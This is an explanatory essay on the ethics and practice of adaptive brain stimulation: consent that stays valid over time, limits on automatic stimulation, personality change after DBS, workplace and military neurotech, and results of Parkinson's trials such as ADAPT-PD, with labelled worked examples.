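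It is probably fairest for the patient and clinician to share the decision. The patient describes what a good month would look like, and the clinician sets the safe range of stimulation. Within that range, the patient's preference should count most, because the patient has to live with the resulting mood. The manufacturer should not set a mood target, because it benefits commercially from cheerful customers whether or not they are better off.

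### Setting a target, step by step

A device's designers or reviewers can work through four decisions before the AI optimises anything. The example is the attention headset from the imaginary trial, and its numbers are illustrative.

The developer should write down the goal in the user's own terms, such as "I make fewer mistakes when I check invoices in the afternoon". A participant could recognise that improvement and someone else could confirm it, whereas "better attention" is too vague to test. The developer should also record why they expect the proxy to track the goal.

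There should be several measures, including at least one from a task the AI never optimises, as in Khan and colleagues' study, and at least one that does not depend on the user's own opinion. Adding them into one total is risky because a large gain in detection could offset a serious loss of sleep.

**Fix what must not worsen.** Limits on each measure avoid that problem. The developer looks for the current x that gives the most benefit G, while every protected measure H stays within an agreed margin δ of its value without stimulation:

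$$\max_x\; G(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_j(x) \ge H_j(0) - \delta_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

For the headset, the plan might look like this:

| Measure | Part it plays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score in a short daily task | Proxy the AI raises | None |
| Errors in invoices, counted by someone who does not know which days had stimulation | Goal | Stop if errors have not fallen after four weeks |
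| Noticing unexpected events on screen | Protected | No more than 3 points worse out of 100 |
| Sleep, from a wrist sensor | Protected | No more than 20 minutes less a night |
| Mood, rated by the participant and by someone close to them | Protected | Review if either reports a marked change, up or down |

A trial also has to be large enough to detect a breach. Suppose changes in the test of unexpected events vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 30 participants, the margin of error around the average change is

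$$1.96 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 3.6\ \text{points}$$

Even if the trial found no change, it could not rule out a loss of 3 points. That would take at least 43 participants, and more for a good chance of success. A finding of "no significant side effects" in a small study is therefore weak assurance. Some participants could also lose more than the average, so the limits should apply to each participant as well as to the group.

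The AI can choose the current within its operating limits, but it should not be able to change the goal, the protected measures or the margins. The participant can lower the target at any time and raise it within the agreed range. Raising it beyond that range should require the agreement of both the participant and a clinician who has no stake in the product. The company should keep a dated record of each change and the reason for it.

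The plan should also say how to handle disagreements. If the participant wants more than the clinician will allow, the old target can stay in place while someone independent gives a second opinion. If the clinician only refuses, the participant may go elsewhere. The man in Tübingen accepted his 3 volts and went home, but he later stopped coming to his check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

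## Obtaining consent that stays valid

A patient's say over a stimulator's target means little if their consent is no longer valid. Informed consent is voluntary agreement from someone who understands what they are agreeing to and has the capacity to decide. One signature is usually enough for an operation because the surgeon does what the form describes and then stops, but an adaptive stimulator keeps acting for years. During that time, the manufacturer may change the software, a clinician may change the target, and the stimulation may change the patient.

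A patient cannot consent separately to each of 345,600 decisions a day, but can agree to the signal the device responds to, the goal it is set to achieve and the limits it operates within. The clinic should ask again before changing any of these, but need not ask about adjustments within the limits. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* also recommends revisiting consent regularly, because mood, identity and dependence on a device can change over time.

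Even a patient's initial consent may be weaker than it looks. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy et al., 2025) reports that many DBS patients later remembered key consent information poorly. Some candidates are desperate, and many overestimate the benefits. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* (Mandarelli, Moretti et al., 2018) points out that most of the disorders treated with DBS may also affect memory, attention and planning. These problems don't show that such patients cannot consent, since people can understand a risk, accept it and later forget the details.

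People who have lived with an implant can help candidates decide whether to join a trial. In the BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), people who took part in implant trials ask researchers to give candidates the contact details of peer groups. They also want candidates to learn how to judge a trial's surgical support, financial protections and post-trial plans, which should cover what happens to the implant if the company fails. Candidates can learn more about daily life with a device from a former participant than from a consent form, though people whose implants went badly may be less willing to talk.

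### A choice between movement and judgement

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes the best-known case of conflicting selves. A 62-year-old man had received DBS of the subthalamic nucleus for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years later, the stimulation made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and insight returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became much worse.

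Leentjens (2017) later explained that as the disease progressed, the margin shrank between too little stimulation for the patient to move and too much for him to think clearly. In the end he could be either bedridden with a sound mind or fairly mobile but disinhibited. He chose to be mobile, and by the usual account he made the choice with the stimulation turned down, when his doctors considered him competent.

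While lucid, the man consented to a state in which he could no longer give valid consent. Treating that decision as binding would respect his choice, but it would also mean ignoring him if he objected later while manic. Following his current wishes instead would let him decide, while manic, whether to stay manic. Neither rule helps the relatives who have to live with the debts, because he could not accept that risk on their behalf.

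Philosophers disagree about what was at stake. Richter contrasts Felicitas Kraemer, who thinks such a decision had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity (being the person one really is), with Walter Glannon, who discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter considers this kind of interpretation speculative, particularly because Kraemer relied on one patient's testimony. A clinician following Kraemer would ask in which state the patient feels like himself, while one following Glannon would ask in which state he can weigh the decision. A clinic has a better chance of testing the second, since a manic patient may feel more like himself than ever.

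Not every case forces such a choice. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after his operation, attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that the aggression varied with the strength of stimulation. They eventually controlled it with a moderate dose of an antipsychotic.

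### How often stimulation changes people

Some patients have said that they feel like a robot or an "electric doll" after deep brain stimulation (DBS). For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease and found that some felt estranged from themselves after DBS. Gilbert distinguishes deteriorative estrangement, in which people feel they have lost themselves or lost control, from restorative estrangement, in which they feel they are recovering a self the illness had taken away. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are.

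Gilbert became one of the main sceptics of the frequent claim that DBS changes personality. He and two colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand studies behind it. Shaw and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their review of 77 publications, of which 65 were opinion pieces or reviews of other work, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 contained original quantitative data. The high share of opinion is unsurprising because they searched specifically for discussions of ethics, but it means that many people are debating a few observations.

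The available data conflict. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the tests used to measure personality change, describes one study in which personality traits improved in 35% of patients and worsened in another 35%. Social adjustment was moderately or severely impaired in 62.5%. A second study by the same researchers found that personality traits did not change and that mood and quality of life improved.

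The way researchers summarise their results could produce a conflict like this. If 35% of patients move up one point on a scale, 35% move down one point and the rest stay put, the average change is

$$0.35(+1) + 0.35(-1) + 0.30(0) = 0$$

although 70% of patients have changed. Whether that explains these two studies is unclear, but a candidate should ask how many people changed and in which direction, and not settle for an average.

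A change after DBS may also have another cause. In *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, clinicians replying to Gilbert stress that Parkinson's disease itself affects brain regions involved in emotion, inhibition and judgement. A few patients and family carers in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* reported that the patient had become more irritable, impulsive, selfish or emotional. One man began to cry easily at films. Some of the changes faded within months and others lasted. Some were exaggerations of traits that had appeared earlier in the disease.

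In psychiatric treatment, a change in the person may be what everyone hoped for. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that such change may be integral to recovery, because a person free of obsessive thoughts can act more in line with what they want. This argument is persuasive for someone who no longer spends six hours a day washing their hands, but less persuasive if they also start gambling.

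About 10% of the patients interviewed for *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease* had feared a change of personality before surgery. The fear usually faded after they discussed it with a clinician. The evidence does not allow clinicians to promise that a patient's personality will stay the same. They can describe the changes other patients have reported, acknowledge that nobody knows reliably how often these occur, and ask which changes the patient would welcome and which would be intolerable.

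### What closed-loop trials record

Trials of closed-loop devices should provide better figures, but most have not collected them. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, a 2025 review by Haag, Starke and colleagues, examined 66 clinical studies, mostly of stimulators for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and tremor. Only one included a dedicated assessment of ethical issues. Where the others mentioned ethics, they mainly confirmed that they had a review board's approval or had followed regulations.

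Haag and colleagues found that 62 of the studies they reviewed examined last-resort treatments for vulnerable groups, and 11 involved children. People who have run out of other options are under the most pressure to consent. Only 9 studies reported measuring quality of life before treatment, while 15 measured it afterwards. Without the earlier measurement, neither the patient nor anyone else has a record to compare with later. Effects on patients' sense of identity also remained largely unexplored.

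The trials reported more on physical safety. Fifty-six studies addressed adverse effects, 8 reported that doctors had removed a device, and 4 reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In one epilepsy study, 9.8% of participants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, most of whom had a history of depression, but another study found no significant difference between real and sham stimulation. A consent form should therefore mention the risk without stating that stimulation causes it, and someone should monitor participants for it.

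These counts have limits. A team may have discussed consent carefully with patients but left it out of a short medical article. Three of the 66 papers also almost certainly describe the same people, since each lists 256 epilepsy patients with the same numbers of women and men. But the gap in quality-of-life data is hard to excuse, because a questionnaire before surgery costs very little.

### Whose judgement prevails

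A patient may ask for one thing before stimulation and want the opposite after it starts. A clinic can prepare for this in several ways, which differ mainly in who gets to decide.

Staged consent splits one large decision into smaller ones. A patient might agree to surgery and fixed stimulation now, decide about adaptive control three months later, and decide separately about any wider limits. At each stage, the patient's current wishes determine only the next step. This works well when it is the device that changes, but by the later stages, the stimulation has had months to affect the person deciding.

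In repeated capacity checks, a clinician tests directly whether the patient can understand the choice, relate it to their own situation, reason about it and express a decision. If the patient passes, the clinician should follow that decision, even if it contradicts a wish the patient carefully wrote down before surgery. The best objection is that a patient can pass while acting on desires that the stimulation produced.

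Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have lost capacity, and that a check detects 90% of them but wrongly fails 10% of everyone else. Then

$$0.9 \times 50 = 45 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 950 = 95$$

About two-thirds of the 140 people who fail the check are competent, so a failed check should lead to a fuller examination by someone else before anyone overrules the patient.

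An advance instruction lets a patient's earlier decision govern treatment, but only after the patient has lost capacity. Ronald Dworkin defended such instructions for dementia, arguing that people have a stake in the shape of their whole lives. Rebecca Dresser replied that the present patient has interests too, and may be content with a life they once dreaded. Her objection applies strongly to brain stimulation, because the patient wrote the instruction without having experienced the state it rules out. The wording also matters a great deal, because "if I become a different person" is too vague for anyone to apply, while a relative can check a specific condition such as "if I borrow more than €2,000 without telling my sister".

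A patient may instead choose a trusted person, who can notice what happens between appointments. The patient decides what powers that person has. Shaw and colleagues describe a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who preferred her more "normal" self after DBS, while her family worried about changes in her political and religious views. The researchers also found that relatives sometimes mourn traits the patient is glad to lose. A trusted person could therefore end up defending the patient's old personality. It is safer to let the trusted person call a review and report what the patient used to want than to let them choose the settings.

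The remaining option is to turn the stimulation down for a trial period and ask the patient again. The patient then decides under less stimulation, which is the closest a clinic can come to consulting the person who signed the consent form. But returning symptoms can also bias the decision. Someone who suddenly cannot get out of bed may agree to anything that restores movement, and someone whose depression returns may see no point in any treatment. Some effects of stimulation may also outlast the trial period.

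### From consent form to disagreement

Ines, an imaginary 58-year-old accountant with Parkinson's disease, is about to receive an adaptive stimulator. She fills in this form with her neurologist and her sister Clara. The figures are illustrative, and countries differ in how binding such a document is.

| Part of the form | What Ines agrees to |
|---|---|
| Stages | Surgery and fixed stimulation now; a separate decision about adaptive control after three months |
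| Limits | A current of 1.5 to 3 milliamps; the clinic asks her before widening the range or following a new brain signal |
| Warning signs | Less than five hours' sleep a night for a week; spending over €3,000 without telling Clara |
| Clara's powers | To see a summary of the device's records and obtain a review within three days, but not to change settings |
| If Ines loses capacity | Doctors gradually lower the stimulation to an agreed level for up to a week, then ask her again |
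| What matters most | "I would rather be stiff than ruin my family" |

Ten months later Ines is quick and cheerful, and sleeps four hours a night. She has put €20,000 of the family's savings into a friend's restaurant. Clara asks for a review. Ines refuses any reduction and says the illness had made her timid for years.

The neurologist first looks for other explanations, since some Parkinson's drugs can also cause reckless spending. A psychiatrist with no connection to the device then assesses whether Ines can make this particular decision. Suppose the psychiatrist finds that she can, because she knows that most of the money may be lost, remembers what she wrote on the form and explains why she has changed her mind. Her present decision then prevails. Clara may well be right about the restaurant, but people without implants also make bad investments. The clinic can decline to raise the current,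 offer Ines a voluntary two-day reduction and see her again within a fortnight, but it should not turn the device down without her knowledge.

Now suppose that Ines cannot grasp that she could lose the money, however often the psychiatrist explains it. After a second doctor confirms that she lacks capacity, the written instruction takes effect and the clinic lowers the stimulation. At the lower setting, she might be appalled and ask for a stricter limit. She might stand by the investment, which would suggest that the implant had little influence on her decision. Or, like Leentjens's patient, she might choose to move freely and lose her judgement.

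That last answer contradicts her form, but it should replace the form if she has regained capacity, because she now knows both states and knew neither when she wrote the form. The clinic should ask her twice, several days apart, in case the first answer was mostly panic at being unable to walk. Her choice covers only her own treatment, so before the clinic turns the stimulation back up, she and Clara need an arrangement that keeps the family's money out of her reach.

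### Freedom to refuse at work and in school

Consent also fails when a person understands everything but doesn't dare to say no. The RAND Europe and Centre for Future Generations study of augmentative BCIs identifies schools, workplaces and defence as settings where people depend on those with power over them. According to Nexithon Technologies, the study recommends judging each use by the ability it changes, who benefits and who bears the risk, and whether people are free to say no. Two of its nine recommendations are to protect the right to refuse and to promote reversibility.

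People are free to refuse only if little happens to them when they do. Nexithon Technologies gives the example of a worker who is told that a headband is optional but knows that promotion depends on wearing it. An employer could look for this pressure by comparing what happens to workers who wear the headband with what happens to those who refuse. If 12 of 40 wearers were promoted within a year but only 2 of 40 refusers were, the headband would hardly be optional, unless the groups had differed in some other way from the start.

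Reversibility protects people who consent and later regret it. An off switch is not enough, because a worker who has relied on a headset for a year may have taken on duties they cannot manage without it. Implants are harder to reverse. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on non-medical implants until researchers properly understand their effects on the mind, along with a mandatory assessment of each device's mental effects. However, a moratorium would limit the evidence that could justify ending it. Studies of patients would provide some, but healthy brains may respond differently.

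From 1 January 2027, California employers may not use AI surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data or infer their emotional state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the ban, Assembly Bill 1883, on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The final text, on GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) page, contains no exception for employees who agree. This makes sense where employers can so easily pressure employees into agreeing, but it also means that a worker who wants a company-run attention headset cannot have one.

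The details leave several openings:

- Neural data means measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system. That covers an EEG headband, but not a camera that judges tiredness from someone's eyelids.
- Employers may still use surveillance tools to ensure safety. A mining company could argue that this permits fatigue headsets, which are among the devices most likely to put workers under pressure.
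- The ban does not apply to some aircraft, space and defence development work, where a tool is reasonably necessary to comply with federal law or a binding federal contract.
- The penalty is at most $500 per violation, though courts can also award punitive damages.
- The law concerns surveillance, so it would not stop an employer from requiring a stimulator that records nothing.

In a school, the same law would protect teachers but not pupils, because it covers only employees. RAND Europe's workshop tested a scenario in which students wore EEG headbands in class. A parent's permission is not enough there, because a pupil who objects cannot easily leave the room, and a pupil whose parents refuse may be the only one without a headband. A school that wants to try the headbands should offer the same lesson without them, avoid using the readings for marks or discipline, and let any pupil take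 the headband off without giving a reason.

### Soldiers with AI-assisted interfaces

Refusing freely is hardest in the armed forces, where declining a superior's suggestion can damage a career even without an order. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) counts stronger capabilities for soldiers among the potential benefits of BCIs and warns that China is becoming the leader in the field. Such competition makes it easy to treat a soldier's reluctance as an obstacle.

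Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* reports that the US Air Force has worked with Neurable to track attention through EEG headphones, and that Aptima is developing a helmet to monitor helicopter pilots. Kamienski expects the next stage to add stimulation to this monitoring. Sternstein's *AI-powered military neurotech* (2026) reports that some scientists worry the ability to monitor a soldier's mental state may outpace the ability to protect the data from misuse.

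Kamienski argues that informed consent is not enough, even when a soldier volunteers. The soldier can agree to use a closed-loop interface without being able to understand how it influences them from moment to moment. Kamienski compares this to autocorrect, which sometimes changes a writer's meaning before the writer notices. The soldier might also feel detached from their own actions, as some deep brain stimulation patients do. If the system misread a signal and contributed to a wrongful killing, it would be hard to say whose decision it had been.

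The comparison with DBS patients is loose, since they had electrodes deep in the brain and soldiers would probably start with headsets. The opposing argument is also serious. Soldiers already give up many choices about their bodies, such as whether to have certain vaccinations. An exhausted pilot endangers a crew and civilians who never agreed to that risk, so a device that reliably prevented errors would protect them as well as the pilot.

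That argument is much stronger for a headset that detects exhaustion than for one that corrects it. A controller that lowers stress whenever it rises might also remove the unease that makes someone question an order, whereas a vaccine doesn't affect a soldier's ability to recognise an unlawful one. Armed forces could reasonably require some fatigue monitoring in dangerous jobs, provided the readings were used for nothing else. Stimulation should be voluntary, and soldiers should give their answer to a doctor outside the chain of command and keep an equivalent post if they refuse. Commanders would then have to plan for units in which only some members use the device, which is a real drawback.

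Volunteers also need to know what happens when they leave the service. Nexithon Technologies lists accountability after service among the matters current defence rules do not cover. Before anyone agrees to an implant, the armed forces should state in writing who will maintain it, who will pay to remove it and who will treat any lasting effects.

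## Setting limits on automatic brain stimulation

Ines's consent form allowed a current of 1.5 to 3 milliamps, but someone has to set those limits for each patient. If the range is too wide, a misleading signal can push the current high enough to cause involuntary movements or slurred speech, while too narrow a range leaves the device little room to adapt. The best-documented method for setting the limits comes from Medtronic's Percept, a deep brain stimulation (DBS) implant with an adaptive mode for Parkinson's disease.

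### Following beta power with one threshold or two

Percept records brain activity through the same electrodes it uses to stimulate. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* that clinicians set it up by looking for a peak in the patient's brain activity between 8 and 30 cycles a second. This range covers the beta band and the slower alpha band just below it. The device then tracks the power in a range 5 cycles a second wide around that peak. In the main trial, 57 of 68 patients (84%) had a usable peak.

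In single-threshold mode, the current rises to its maximum within 250 milliseconds when the signal goes above the threshold, and drops to its minimum as quickly when the signal falls below it. This is meant to cut short long bursts of beta activity. Dual-threshold mode changes the current over minutes and holds it steady while the signal is between two thresholds. This suits the slower rise and fall of symptoms as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off.

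For dual-threshold mode, the trial's clinicians chose the settings in this order:

1. **Maximum current.** With the patient off medication, they found the highest safe current that controlled symptoms with as few side effects as possible.
2. **Minimum current.** With medication working, they found the lowest current that still controlled symptoms.
3. **Upper threshold.** With the patient off medication and the current at its minimum, they averaged the signal over 30 seconds. A signal that high suggests that the minimum is no longer enough.
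4. **Lower threshold.** They repeated the measurement at the maximum current.
5. **Rate of change.** The current took 2.5 minutes to ramp up and 5 minutes to ramp down by default, and clinicians could set either to between 1 and 10 minutes.
6. **Check.** After the patient took medication, they examined the patient while the device adapted, and adjusted the minimum if symptoms broke through.

The signal also has to stay beyond a threshold for a set time, called the onset duration, before the current changes. In the trial this was 1.2 to 2 seconds in dual-threshold mode, so that a brief fluctuation in the signal would not change the current.

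Setting a minimum current is as important as setting a maximum. Earlier experiments let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned.

The limits depend almost entirely on the clinician, because the software permits far more than any patient needs. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) lists a selectable range of 0 to 25.5 milliamps for both limits. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes eight patients in Berlin. Among those who stayed on the adaptive mode with the same electrode contact, the average maximum was about 2.3 milliamps. If a misplaced decimal point turned 2.3 into 23, the value would still be within the selectable range, though another check might catch the error.

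Patients can pause the adaptation from a handheld controller. Stimulation then continues at a fixed current that the clinician chose beforehand, which is much safer than stopping it. According to the FDA, people who cannot operate the controller and have nobody to help them should not receive the system.

### An hour of adaptive stimulation

Suppose a patient has these settings. They are all invented, though the currents are close to the Berlin averages:

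| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum current | 1.8 and 2.3 milliamps |
| Lower and upper thresholds | 250 and 500, in the device's own units |
| Rise from minimum to maximum | 2.5 minutes, or 0.2 milliamps a minute |
| Fall from maximum to minimum | 5 minutes, or 0.1 milliamps a minute |
| Fixed current when paused | 2.0 milliamps |

If P is the measured power, I is the present current and Δt is the time since the last update in minutes, the controller computes

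$$I_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} \min(I + 0.2\,\Delta t,\; 2.3) & \text{if } P > 500 \\ I & \text{if } 250 \le P \le 500 \\ \max(I - 0.1\,\Delta t,\; 1.8) & \text{if } P < 250 \end{cases}$$

Leaving out the second or two of onset duration, an hour might go like this:

| Time | What is happening | Signal | Current (milliamps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:15 | Medication is working | 200 | Stays at the minimum, 1.8 |
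| 10:15–10:20 | It begins to wear off | 350 | Holds at 1.8 |
| 10:20–10:22 | Stiffness returns | 600 | Rises to 2.2 |
| 10:22–10:35 | The extra stimulation helps | 400 | Holds at 2.2 |
| 10:35–10:45 | The next dose takes effect | 220 | Falls to 1.8 by 10:39, then stays there |
| 10:45–10:55 | The patient walks to a shop | 650 | Rises to 2.3 by 10:47:30, then stays there |
| 10:55–11:00 | The patient sits down | 220 | Falls to 1.8 |

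The reading at 10:45 is misleading because walking has disturbed the recording. Medication is still working, and the patient's true beta power is still about 220. Busch and colleagues found this in one patient, whose current rose during walks and fell afterwards. If the patient in the example gets involuntary movements above 2.1 milliamps while medication is working, they will have them from 10:46:30 until 10:57. Those movements can also disturb the recording, so the current might stay high even after the patient sits down.

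Without a maximum, ten minutes of false readings would have raised the current to 3.8 milliamps. The slow ramp also helps, because a one-minute false reading would have added only 0.2 milliamps. In single-threshold mode, the current would have reached its maximum almost at once.

The patient could pause the device. Doing so during the walk would have lowered the current to 2.0 milliamps, but doing so at 10:40, when the current was at its minimum, would have raised it. Patients need to know this before they leave the clinic, because someone who feels overstimulated may pause the device expecting the current to drop.

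### Limits for when the signal is wrong

The trial's clinicians set the maximum current while the patient was off medication and the minimum while medication was working. These limits make sense if the signal is accurate, since the current should be high only when medication has worn off. If the signal is misleading, the device can deliver the maximum or minimum current at the wrong time.

Busch and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the maximum while medication is working, when too much stimulation is most likely to cause involuntary movements. In four of their eight patients, a minimum chosen with medication working was too low, and they advise testing the minimum off medication in such cases.

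There may be no current that passes both tests. Suppose a patient needs at least 2.2 milliamps off medication but tolerates at most 2.1 when the medication is working. Any fixed current will then be wrong for part of the day, which is why adaptive stimulation appeals to this patient. The clinician has to rely on the signal to some extent and decide which mistake would be worse. Too little current may be worse for someone who often falls when stiff, and too much may be worse for someone whose speech becomes unintelligible. Busch and colleagues suggest starting with cautious limits and widening them gradually once the current reliably matches the patient's condition.

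Limits can also hide a failure, because a device can stay within them after it has stopped adapting. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at its minimum or maximum in 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres that Busch and colleagues were treating. A stuck device delivers constant stimulation at a level nobody chose for constant use. One patient's thresholds were too high because they came from a short recording in the clinic. The Berlin team prefers several days of recordings at home, and initial thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of daytime beta power. The signal would then spend about half the day between the thresholds, until the adaptive stimulation began to change it.

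Patients needed about eight programming visits on average, and one gave up because the expected benefit didn't justify the trouble of the visits. For the patient whose device responded wrongly to walking, the team switched to recordings from the less affected side of the brain, lowered the maximum and lengthened the onset duration to 3.6 seconds. The longer onset would filter out a stumble but not a ten-minute walk.

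If a patient has two implanted stimulators, one may also pick up the other's pulses and respond to them as if they were brain activity. According to the FDA summary, the labelling tells clinicians not to use the adaptive mode in such patients.

### What the Parkinson's trials found

The main evidence comes from ADAPT-PD, a trial at ten centres in the US, Canada and Europe. Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) report it in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*. The trial enrolled 68 people who were already stable on fixed stimulation. After up to two months of adjustment, those who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days in each, in random order and without knowing which mode they were in. Those who tolerated only one spent 30 days in that mode.

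Participants recorded in a diary, every half hour, whether their symptoms were under control and whether involuntary movements were troubling them. A participant met the goal if their time with controlled symptoms and no troubling movements was at most two hours a day shorter than on fixed stimulation. In dual-threshold mode 91% of participants met the goal, and in single-threshold mode 79% did. Both figures are well above the 50% the trial required, but they do not show how many participants improved, because someone who lost an hour and a half a day would still have met the goal.

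Participants gained an average of 1.3 good hours a day in dual-threshold mode and 0.6 in single-threshold mode, according to Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*. But individual results varied widely. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, report that 22 people did better and 13 worse in dual-threshold mode, while 13 did better and 16 worse in single-threshold mode. A clinician should therefore compare each patient's results with that patient's own record on fixed stimulation, and be willing to switch back.

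Three features of the trial weaken its conclusions:

- **Participants knew when stimulation was adaptive.** Only the choice between the two adaptive modes was blind. People who volunteer for a new treatment and know they are receiving it may record better days.
- **The two-hour threshold was post hoc.** The researchers adopted it after the trial had started because the original rule made a false success too likely. The new rule was stricter, so they were not moving the goalposts in their own favour. An earlier conference report, *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2024), had given success rates of 95% and 92%, apparently under the looser rule. But the FDA says the change rules out formal confirmatory statistics.
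- **Many people left early.** Of the 68 who enrolled, 23 dropped out before the 30-day tests, many because they had no usable signal. Medtronic advertises that 98% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation, which refers to the 44 of 45 who chose to continue after those tests. They make up 65% of everyone who enrolled.

Single-threshold mode delivered 15% less electrical energy than fixed stimulation, but Medtronic reports that the battery's expected life fell by a median of 4% a year in this mode. Recording brain signals also uses power. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite an estimate that it increases consumption by up to about 15%.

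Most side effects occurred while clinicians were finding the right settings. HMP Global Learning Network reports 60 stimulation-related adverse events in that phase, and reprogramming resolved all but one, a case of insomnia. About a quarter of patients had involuntary movements in this phase, and nearly as many had worse Parkinson's symptoms. During the 30-day tests, 8 of 35 people had stimulation-related events in single-threshold mode and 5 of 40 in dual-threshold mode, none of them serious. No serious device-related events occurred in the next ten months. Clinics should therefore offer the most support in the first weeks, when patients go home with settings that may still be wrong.

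A much smaller trial, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn and colleagues, 2024), did hide from patients whether their stimulation was adaptive. Four men received both adaptive and carefully optimised fixed stimulation in a randomised crossover. The controllers tracked gamma activity, a rhythm faster than beta that locks on to half the stimulation frequency, about 65 cycles a second. Gamma grows stronger when medication is working, so the controllers lowered the current when the signal was high, the reverse of the rule for beta. Time with each man's most bothersome symptom fell by about half, according to *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, and quality of life improved.

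This is better evidence that adapting the stimulation causes the benefit, but it comes from only four men, each with a signal chosen for him individually. It cannot show how the commercial beta-based system would perform in a blind comparison, and nobody has yet run a large one.

### Why depression is harder

Parkinson's disease is unusually well suited to this approach. Clinicians can see stiffness, and symptoms ease and return several times a day as medication takes effect and wears off, which gives clinicians many chances to check the signal against them. Parkinson's is still the only condition for which the FDA has approved adaptive DBS, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*, a 2026 handbook chapter.

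In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported on the patient with severe depression whose symptoms lifted quickly. They spent days recording from temporary electrodes to find a signal that followed her symptoms, and settled on gamma activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. When the implant detected this activity, it sent a six-second burst of stimulation to part of the brain's reward circuitry. The researchers capped the bursts at 300 a day, or 30 minutes in total. Unlike a maximum current alone, a daily cap limits the harm from a signal that keeps triggering stimulation by mistake.

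The result shows that the approach can work in one person, but it does not give clinicians a signal to look for in other patients comparable to beta power in Parkinson's disease. Beta power itself has only weak and inconsistent links with mood.

Later work has used brain signals more to track recovery than to trigger stimulation. In 2023, Sankaraleengam Alagapan and colleagues studied ten people receiving fixed stimulation for severe depression. They found a pattern of brain activity that changed over weeks as patients recovered. In one patient, it shifted about a month before a relapse. A signal that slow could help a psychiatrist decide when to see a patient, but it would be of little use to a controller that acts within seconds.

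The state a device should aim for is also less certain than the signal it measures. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020), one researcher points out that "normal" is harder to define for mood or anxiety than for tremor, where it means no tremor. Another imagines a device that mistakes a patient's happiness at a family wedding for hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, and corrects it, making the patient depressed again during the party.

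Even a safe fallback is harder to choose for depression. A Parkinson's patient who pauses automatic control usually returns to a fixed current that has worked for months. A depression patient whose implant has only delivered bursts in response to a detected signal has no such setting. Stopping the bursts might bring the depression back, while constant stimulation would be a new treatment. Before switching on automatic control for depression, a research team should therefore test a fixed setting or show that the patient can safely go without stimulation for a while.

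### Who may adjust what

Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of them working on adaptive DBS trials, and 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. The interviewees disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted patients to be able to reject an adjustment, and one suggested that the device announce when it was about to turn itself down so that the patient could override it. With dozens of adjustments a day, patients would soon stop reading such messages, but the idea could work for rare, large changes.

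Others thought that patients could have too much control, especially over stimulation of the reward system. The usual cautionary example is the woman who spent whole days stimulating herself in 1986. Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported that she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current, so a limit has to be set where the patient's controller cannot change it. She could still see the problem and at times begged her family to restrict her access, but she soon demanded the stimulator back because she could not keep to her decision without help.

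A limit on pleasurable stimulation should therefore also cover how often patients can use it. But her case isn't a reason to avoid giving Parkinson's patients a pause button, because pausing stimulation doesn't give them a rewarding dose.

Not all patients want more control. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Klein in which most people with conventional DBS preferred clinicians to have the main control over settings. But those patients were judging an option they did not have, and people may reasonably leave the settings to a doctor while still wanting to be able to override them when no doctor is available. Patients also notice problems that adapting the current does not solve. One patient treated by Busch and colleagues went back to fixed stimulation because of persistent trouble walking.

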